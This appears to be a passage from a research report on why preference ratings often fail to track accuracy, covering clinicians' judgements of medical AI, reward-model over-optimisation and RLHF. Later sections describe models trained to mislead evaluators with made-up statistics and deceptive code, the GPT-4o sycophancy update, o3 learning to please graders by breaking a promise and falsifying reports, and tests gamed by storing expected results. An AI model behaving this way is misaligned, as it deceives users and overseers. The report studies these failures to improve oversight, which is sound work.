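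Most participants preferred the chatbot that departed from the guidelines. They could see what each chatbot recommended, but from their experience of medical care they expected the treatment that this one recommended. The researchers then added a short explanation to the guideline advice, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't one. Among 100 new participants, preferences shifted towards the guideline advice, both among people with a degree and among those who had left school by grade 12. The two groups were convenience samples from one campus, and they judged only three illnesses. Still, the results suggest that a developer can sometimes narrow the gap between preference and accuracy by explaining the accurate answer better.

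Patients' satisfaction can also differ from clinicians' scores for the same replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 Stanford experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 30 lay people and six clinicians assessed replies to 59 patient messages. The lay people were more satisfied with the AI's replies than with clinicians', but their satisfaction did not necessarily match the clinicians' scores for information quality and empathy. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 70.9% of 275 Australians preferred an AI-written summary to a human-written one. In their comments, they considered relevance, completeness and ease of use, which matter to patients but don't show whether a summary is correct.

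### When clinicians prefer the more accurate answers

Interest in this question grew after a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which three evaluators compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to patients' questions on a public forum. The evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers higher for both quality and empathy. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) repeats these figures. But the evaluators didn't check the answers for factual errors, and ChatGPT's answers were much longer, with a median of 211 words compared with 52 for physicians' answers.

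A later study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), checked for errors and got the opposite result. It used 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. Three evaluators with different levels of experience compared the centre's answers with those the researchers got in 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, an old free version.

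| Evaluator | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found a factual error in the physicians' answer | Found a factual error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1 year's experience) | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Advanced (4 years) | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert (23 years) | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

ChatGPT made some serious errors. It described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. The worst errors in the physicians' answers were omissions, such as not mentioning that two drugs taken together increase the risk of bleeding.

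Preferences and error counts agreed here, but the errors alone don't explain the preferences. The advanced evaluator preferred the physicians' answer on 68 questions but found errors in only 23 of ChatGPT's answers, so on at least 45 questions this evaluator preferred the physicians' answer without finding an error in ChatGPT's. The evaluators also agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better, but much less about which answers contained errors.

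One explanation is that the physicians' answers were unusually good. A team drafted each one and a senior physician approved it, typically after 30 minutes to two hours of work. Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT with short forum replies, which were easier to beat. The Hannover questions were also harder, and nearly all concerned a particular patient. ChatGPT received them in German, and it had much less training data in German than in English. Finally, the evaluators were physicians, and the form that asked for their preference also asked them to look for errors.

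The evaluators may also have been biased. All three co-wrote the paper, and they correctly identified almost every ChatGPT answer as AI-written, even though the researchers had removed obvious clues. A dislike of AI advice could have affected both their preferences and how hard they looked for errors. So the study doesn't show how often clinicians would prefer the more accurate answer if they couldn't tell who had written it.

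Preference ratings and accuracy scores can also agree on answers to patients' questions. In a 2024 dermatology study by Reynolds and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues summarise, physicians and non-physicians mostly preferred physicians' replies over ChatGPT's, and the physicians' replies also scored higher for accuracy. The study again tested the old GPT-3.5, so neither study shows how a current model would do.

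### The largest direct comparison

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan and colleagues used 26,804 comparisons from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate AI answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries chose between answers and scored them from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. The platform hid which of 13 models had written each answer. The researchers counted a score of −1 or −2 as a failure, meaning that the answer could mislead someone or was unsafe.

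Their table lists 12 of the models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in order of Bradley–Terry strength. The last column shows which models also had to interpret images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

| Model, most preferred first | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Assessed on ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
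| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
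| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The model clinicians preferred most had the highest harmlessness failure rate. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-lowest rate, but clinicians ranked it eleventh. However, the second and third most preferred models had two of the three lowest failure rates.

For 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician also scored both answers. The table below divides these comparisons into three groups, using the researchers' contradiction and non-informativeness rates.

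| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Same score | Preferred answer scored lower (contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the preferred answer scored no higher than the other in 39% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and that in 19.8% it had no advantage on any criterion. But in nearly all of those cases the two answers had equal scores. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians preferred the answer they had scored as safer in 93% of cases, and when the accuracy scores differed, they preferred the one they had scored as more accurate in 97%.

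That agreement may be overstated, because the same clinicians chose between the answers and scored them. A clinician who misses an error won't count it against the answer in either task.

### What surface features explained

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict each vote from different sets of features. They measured success with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictions are no better than a coin flip and approaches 1 as they become perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness scores together reached 0.551, while a "surface" group (length and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness) reached 0.588. Refusals and advice to seek further care reached only 0.0002, so clinicians' dislike of cautious answers can't account for much of the gap.

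All the features together reached 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the figure by about 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by about 0.14. We would expect a much higher combined figure if the two groups carried separate information, but most of what each group explains is shared, probably because good answers tend to be good in several ways.

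The surface group's slight lead is also a poor measure of how much clinicians care about presentation, because the group includes completeness, which isn't a surface feature in medicine. The reply about the baby's fever omits the emergency warning, so a clinician who preferred a fuller answer because it included the warning would be choosing the safer one. A fairer comparison would separate missing medical content from length and writing style.

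### Why the model ranking is hard to interpret

The models didn't all face the same cases. The five models in the table that had to read ECG images failed on accuracy in 26% to 42% of ratings, while none of the others failed in more than 18.4%. ECGs were hard, with 89.9% of answers in that category failing on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 38.2% in pathology and 0.5% in endocrinology. A model's failure rate therefore depends heavily on which specialties its cases came from.

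Case mix can make preference rankings conflict with safety rankings even when every vote favours the safer answer. Suppose model X answers hard cases and gives harmful advice in 18% of them, while its opponents do so in 30%. Model Y answers easy cases and gives harmful advice in 5%, while its opponents do so in 2%. X will win more often than it loses and Y will do the opposite, so X can rank above Y even though its rate of harmful advice is more than three times as high. This may help explain why clinicians' votes agreed so well with their own safety scores while the model rankings did not.

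Parts of the paper also contradict each other. The text says that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy, but the only negative average in the table is −0.09, for the accuracy of Qwen-VL Max, which ranked ninth. A figure reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures. This would mean that preferred models failed less often if the researchers used preference scores, but more often if they used rank numbers, with 1 as the most preferred.

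Neither fits the table. If we rank its 12 models from most to least preferred and from fewest to most harmlessness failures, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.06, with a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.6 by the formula given earlier. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate preference for either safer or more harmful models. Among the seven models that didn't face ECG images, the correlation is −0.21, but seven models are too few to show much.

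The breakdown by length has similar problems. It gives harmlessness failure rates of 22.6% for short answers and 49.7% for long ones, although no model in the main table has a rate above 18.0%. The paper also reports that preference and safety scores were negatively related for both lengths, but preference had a correlation of 0.62 with accuracy for short answers and 0.01 for long ones. The 0.62 correlation is the paper's strongest sign that preference can track accuracy, but it needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

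The preference ranking did not identify the safest models. The study doesn't show that clinicians are drawn to unsafe answers, and their individual votes suggest they aren't. To compare the models' safety, researchers would need to give all of them the same cases and report failures by specialty.

Elhassan and colleagues propose a new ranking that gives safety scores priority. They count a vote as a win for answer B if the clinician preferred answer A but scored B higher for harmlessness or accuracy, and then recalculate the Bradley–Terry scores. In the comparisons with complete scores, this could change at most 6.1% of votes. Several models still moved up or down, partly because some already had almost equal scores.

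The rule is crude. It treats a one-point difference like a four-point one, and it can reverse a vote for a much more accurate answer because the other answer was slightly more harmless. It also leaves ties unchanged and can't correct for case mix. The researchers say that the new order isn't a definitive safety ranking.

### Newer models, and the trouble with asking about accuracy

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) tested more recent models on questions that physicians had asked in practice. In the study, 149 US physicians compared answers to questions in their own specialties. They said which answer was better on each of five qualities, including accuracy and clinical usefulness, rather than giving an overall preference. The table shows the results as win rates, with each tie counted as half a win.

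| Assistant | Win rate for accuracy | Win rate for clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 62% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 40% |

Gemini and Claude were level on accuracy, but physicians found Gemini's answers more useful. A single overall vote would have hidden that difference. OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians, was ahead on both measures. Its maker supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. The physicians didn't know which assistant had written which answer, and OpenEvidence also did well among those without an account, though its margin was smaller.

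These accuracy ratings still only compare answers, so someone would have to list the mistakes to find out whether GPT-5.5 made more of them. Every assistant won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, so its low rating may partly reflect brevity. Physicians took a median of about two minutes to submit their ratings, which leaves little time to look up a dose or read a cited trial.

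Using language models as judges wouldn't solve this. When Feng and colleagues had three of the assistants judge the same answers, they generally agreed with the physicians about the best one but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer the same 620 questions and rank all the answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight, even though the researchers had hidden which model wrote each answer. A fairer panel would leave out any judge from the same company as a model it assesses.

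### Clinicians checking AI drafts

Several large US health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician then sends the draft, edits it or writes a new reply. The clinician is the last check on the AI's errors, and may scrutinize a draft less if it reads well.

That check matters because some drafts are unsafe. In a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. In live use, clinicians used 12% of drafts in one study in the review and 20% in another. These rates don't measure how well clinicians spot errors, because clinicians may reject a draft for its tone or ignore the tool altogether.

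Overall ratings of draft replies to patients may be a poor measure of their errors. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared draft replies to 51 patient messages. Some drafts came from two systems that a hospital ran itself, and others came from Epic, a supplier of medical record software. The clinicians gave the hospital's drafts higher overall scores and expected them to need less editing. The two sets of drafts differed most in completeness and empathy and less in correctness. A hospital that wants fewer wrong statements should therefore look at the correctness scores separately.

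Clinicians may also like drafts that don't save them time. In a 2024 trial by Garcia and colleagues, also covered in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion but spent just as long reading and writing messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. It warns that correcting a draft may take longer than writing a reply. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft* (2026) points out that clinicians may instead leave the weak parts uncorrected and send them to the patient.

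Subtle errors are the most likely to get past clinicians. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) predicted that obvious flaws would put clinicians off a draft while errors of reasoning would go unnoticed, and it found relatively more of these subtle errors in the drafts that clinicians used. They included failing to refer a patient for more urgent care and not saying which symptoms should prompt a return visit. The used drafts didn't necessarily have more errors in total, since clinicians may have rejected the drafts with obvious flaws.

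The way clinicians edit AI drafts also matters. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The ophthalmologists wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and changed others by telling the AI what to revise. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. The drafts were generally accurate, but the researchers saw signs of automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily.

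Planting errors is the best way to measure automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists put a mammogram in the right diagnostic category.

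| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Checking a drafted message is a different task from reading an image, so these percentages don't carry over. Researchers could run a similar test for messages by planting wrong doses and other known errors in some drafts, mixing those with sound drafts, and counting how many errors clinicians would send to a patient. They should also record how often clinicians wrongly change a sound draft.

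The test should include missing warnings as well as false statements, because reviewers may be much better at catching one than the other. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it also reports that omissions can be particularly hard to spot, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. For a message about a baby's fever, a short checklist covering the baby's age and temperature might help more than carefully rereading the draft.

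## What training on preferences does to accuracy and to raters

A rater who misses an error when comparing answers for training can do more lasting damage than a clinician who misses the same kind of error in an AI draft. The clinician sends one bad message, but the assistant can learn from the rating that such errors score well.

In an invented example, an assistant answers a question correctly 60% of the time, makes an obvious error 35% of the time, and makes a hidden error, such as citing a made-up statistic, 5% of the time. Raters approve of 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the obvious errors, but 85% of the hidden errors, because the statistic sounds authoritative. Suppose the reward model learns these approval rates perfectly.

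Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

`new share of an answer ∝ starting share × exp(β × reward)`

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Strength of training | Correct | Obvious error | Hidden error | Raters' approval |
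|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 60% | 35% | 5% | 59% |
| Light (β = 5) | 88% | 3% | 9% | 79% |
| Strong (β = 50) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| Very strong (β = 100) | 7% | 0% | 93% | 85% |

Light training makes the assistant much more accurate, because raters could see most of its errors. Once the obvious errors are gone, the only way to gain more approval is to make hidden errors, which have an advantage of just five points. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only that would see steady progress. More ratings from the same people wouldn't help, since the reward model already predicts their ratings perfectly.

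### When the reward model misjudges the raters

Real reward models also make mistakes about what raters like. Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher measured reward goes with better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human raters because they needed far more ratings than they could afford. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised an assistant against those smaller models.

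The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. In the simplest method, the assistant writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. The gold score then follows this curve:

`gold score = d × (a − b × d)`

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the assistant's usual ones, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a / 2b. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, picking from about 150 answers gives the highest gold score. Picking from 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a score about a third lower. Reinforcement learning produces a similar curve, but with log d instead of d inside the brackets.

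Random mistakes in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in quality. If its mistakes vary as much as the true quality of answers does, an answer that scores two points above average is typically only one point better than average. But under the usual assumptions about random error, a higher score still typically means a better answer. For quality to fall, the reward model must be systematically wrong about some of the answers that optimisation finds.

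Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

Gains from preference training grow slowly as ratings are added. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results just as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for this exact formula.

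The pattern also held when random noise made a third of the comparisons differ from the gold model's true preference. Both studies measure how far an assistant drifts from the gold model's preferences, and neither measures whether its answers are true. Errors that raters share would be an additional problem, because their mistakes don't average out if they all overlook the same made-up statistics.

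Developers can skip the separate reward model and train an assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation with this method too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length during training did not solve the problem.

### What reward models like more than people do

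*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor five surface features more than people do: length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. In one example, plain advice that exercise helps with blood pressure became a claim that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

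On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but so did most people, and the disagreement rate for lists was only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was over 50%, so the models predicted people's choices worse than chance. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people differ and three raters is a small panel.

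The bias can come from ordinary training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs that the reward models had learned from, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it. That preference was weaker when jargon was the main difference between the answers, possibly because in ordinary data jargon often appears alongside other things that raters like. A reward model can't easily separate jargon from those other things, and an assistant can add jargon without adding them. Across the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

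Vagueness has the closest link to accuracy. The claim that exercise "supports health" is harder to prove wrong than an explanation of how it lowers the risk of diabetes. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may therefore penalise vague claims less.

The researchers also tested three general-purpose language models as judges, which chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with a language model can therefore make this bias worse. The researchers used only single questions in English and did not train an assistant with the biased reward models.

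### Testing people before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models and then tested whether people could still spot the models' errors. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a hard competition problem. The right answers to the questions came from careful readers with no time limit, and the programs were checked with an average of 34 tests each.

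The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of earlier arguments.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from Arena votes.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. A pilot study had found that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

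The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. They judged whether each output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training, and earned more when they were right. "Approval" here means that an evaluator trying to detect errors thought the output was correct, which is different from a preference rating.

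| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of right and wrong outputs. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

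Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

### What the wrong answers looked like

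Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to learn what had fooled them. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then ended up defending the other, or made up evidence unrelated to its choice. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its evidence more convincing. It backed a wrong answer to a question about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. In other cases it quoted real passages selectively, so even a reader who checked the quotation would find it in the text.

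The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. In one pair, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The trained model also wrote programs with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

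The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to a queue of customers. The untrained model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and the evaluator saw the flaw at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

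A control experiment used the same training method but rewarded the model only for right answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and people approved far fewer wrong outputs than after the original training, but overall approval rose only slightly or fell. The control training had not rewarded the question-answering model for explaining itself well, so evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. Someone comparing the two trained models by approval could therefore have chosen the less accurate one.

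### A replication that failed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up caused much of the effect. They reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward and found that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The code had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, leaving about 86% to 88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. The reward model hadn't seen the passage. The assistant therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward model could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

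When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In another test, they cut the passages again but switched to a newer assistant model, had it reason before answering, and told the reward model to judge correctness. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the measured reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on other parts of the setup.

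The original team replied that it had left the information out deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of some raters, such as people who judge a summary without its source. But a developer would normally give the assistant the whole document. Wen and colleagues' paper had also presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning the cuts.

The human results still show that people are easier to mislead after a model trains against a reward that can't check the facts. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would have been better or worse at judging their more accurate model's remaining errors.

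The programming result is less affected but still has problems. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The reward was also a check with two tests rather than a model of human ratings. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. Even so, the experiment shows that training on a weak verifiable reward can produce programs that fool people.

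Preference training can also make an assistant more accurate, as it did for InstructGPT and for Stiennon and colleagues' summarisers. In both projects, raters had detailed instructions and could see many of the errors, and the developers penalised the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. These conditions resemble the light training in the invented example.

### Time limits and model size

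A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Evaluators had three minutes, so they could check a few quotations but otherwise had to rely on the argument. More time would probably have helped, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit. They point out that visitors to public rating sites may spend only about a minute on a comparison. The results may not apply to paid raters in medical or legal projects, who might have much longer.

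Larger models could mislead raters either more or less. The original question-answering model was right only about half the time, so persuasion was an easier way to gain approval than accuracy. A more capable model can gain approval by being right more often, but its remaining errors may also be harder to find. Gao and colleagues compared assistants with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from optimisation, but the gap between measured and gold score was almost the same. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the gold score came from a model rather than from people, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people would judge a current assistant.

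### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

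OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the new reward had probably increased the flattery further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. These ratings came from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes, without a rater's instructions to look for faults.

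Before release, the update's scores on OpenAI's own test sets were fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they had not named flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease, and it decided to release the update.

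OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and made-up facts, as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good;
- add tests for flattery, and improve its other tests;
- give more weight to testers' hands-on impressions;
- sometimes let volunteers try an update first;
- announce small updates too, with their known limitations.

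The company also wrote in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, and a user who likes being agreed with today may regret it next month.

OpenAI made several changes in the update at once and published no approval rates or error counts, so it's unclear from its account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The account does show that a user test can have the same bias as the training signal. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, other users will probably like the flattering model in a trial.

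### Learning what the grader wants

An assistant may learn particular habits that graders happen to reward, or it may learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for the general strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. That run was for capabilities and included no safety training. The graders in the study are programs that score code, not human raters.

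The difficulty is that a model which wants to please its grader and one which wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore separated the two:

1. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
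2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, so that it would come to believe them.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of what the model had learned about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

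The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often chose what the grader preferred when it conflicted with what users or leadership wanted, or even with EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the trend.

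These findings come from one training run, and the study did not test whether training on human preferences has the same effect. If it does, giving raters a better way to spot one kind of error might teach the assistant only that these raters check for it. The assistant could then make fewer errors on a test it recognises than in work that shows no sign of being checked.

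## Which signal to train on

An assistant that learns to satisfy its grader will also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Raters overlook errors that are hard to see, and an automatic check misses anything nobody wrote a test for, so a developer who trains on only one of these signals accepts the mistakes it misses. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 combine a check with a second score to reduce both kinds of mistake.

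### The case for error detection

The best reason to reward correct answers, or finding real problems, is that raters can't reward what they don't notice. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, rewards that didn't properly test correctness made models more convincing without making them more correct. A program that compares answers with known solutions isn't affected by a confident tone, and it can grade millions of answers for little money.

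A check covers only what it can identify as right or wrong, which may be less than it seems. Even in mathematics, where most problems have one answer, that answer can be written in several forms. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) graded 750 answers to 250 problems that are hard to check automatically. The strictest rule-based program accepted 10.1% of the correct answers, while the best accepted 68.4% of them and no wrong ones. A reward model for mathematics, at its most lenient setting, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

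An incomplete check is still useful for the errors it covers, but qualities it doesn't measure may get worse. For example, a model trained only to pass tests gets no reward for writing readable code.

Rewarding detection can also encourage a reviewer to report too much. If it earns one point for each real problem and loses nothing for a false alarm, every comment with any chance of being right is worth making. The remedy is to charge for false alarms. If each one costs k points, a comment pays only when

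`P(correct) > k / (1 + k)`

A penalty of a quarter of a point per false alarm sets the threshold at 20%, and a penalty of one point sets it at 50%. This works only if someone can tell a false alarm from a real problem that is missing from the answer key.

Finally, models can game a check, for example by writing a program that stores the expected test results. But developers can add tests once they discover the trick, which is easier than making thousands of raters more attentive. The problem may also be shrinking. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

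### The case for preference

Preference ratings can capture faults that nobody thought to test for, such as an explanation that is patronising or answers the wrong question. Ratings are also evidence of whether people will keep using an assistant. This matters for error detection too, because an AI code reviewer can't catch errors if developers switch it off.

The objection to training on preference ratings is that raters reward appearance as well as substance. Developers can correct for the features they know about, such as length or formatting, but training can reinforce others.

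Developers can learn whether people use a tool by releasing it, without training on anyone's votes, as a supporter of detection might point out. But usage figures arrive after most of the training is over, and developers can rarely tell from them which of two correct answers was easier to follow.

Much of this dispute depends on how often raters and checkers are right about a particular kind of question, and developers can measure that.

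### Whom to believe when they disagree

Suppose two assistants review the same program and only one catches a real problem. An automatic checker picks assistant A's review, and a rater picks B's. On earlier items with known answers, the checker was right 90% of the time and unaided raters 60%.

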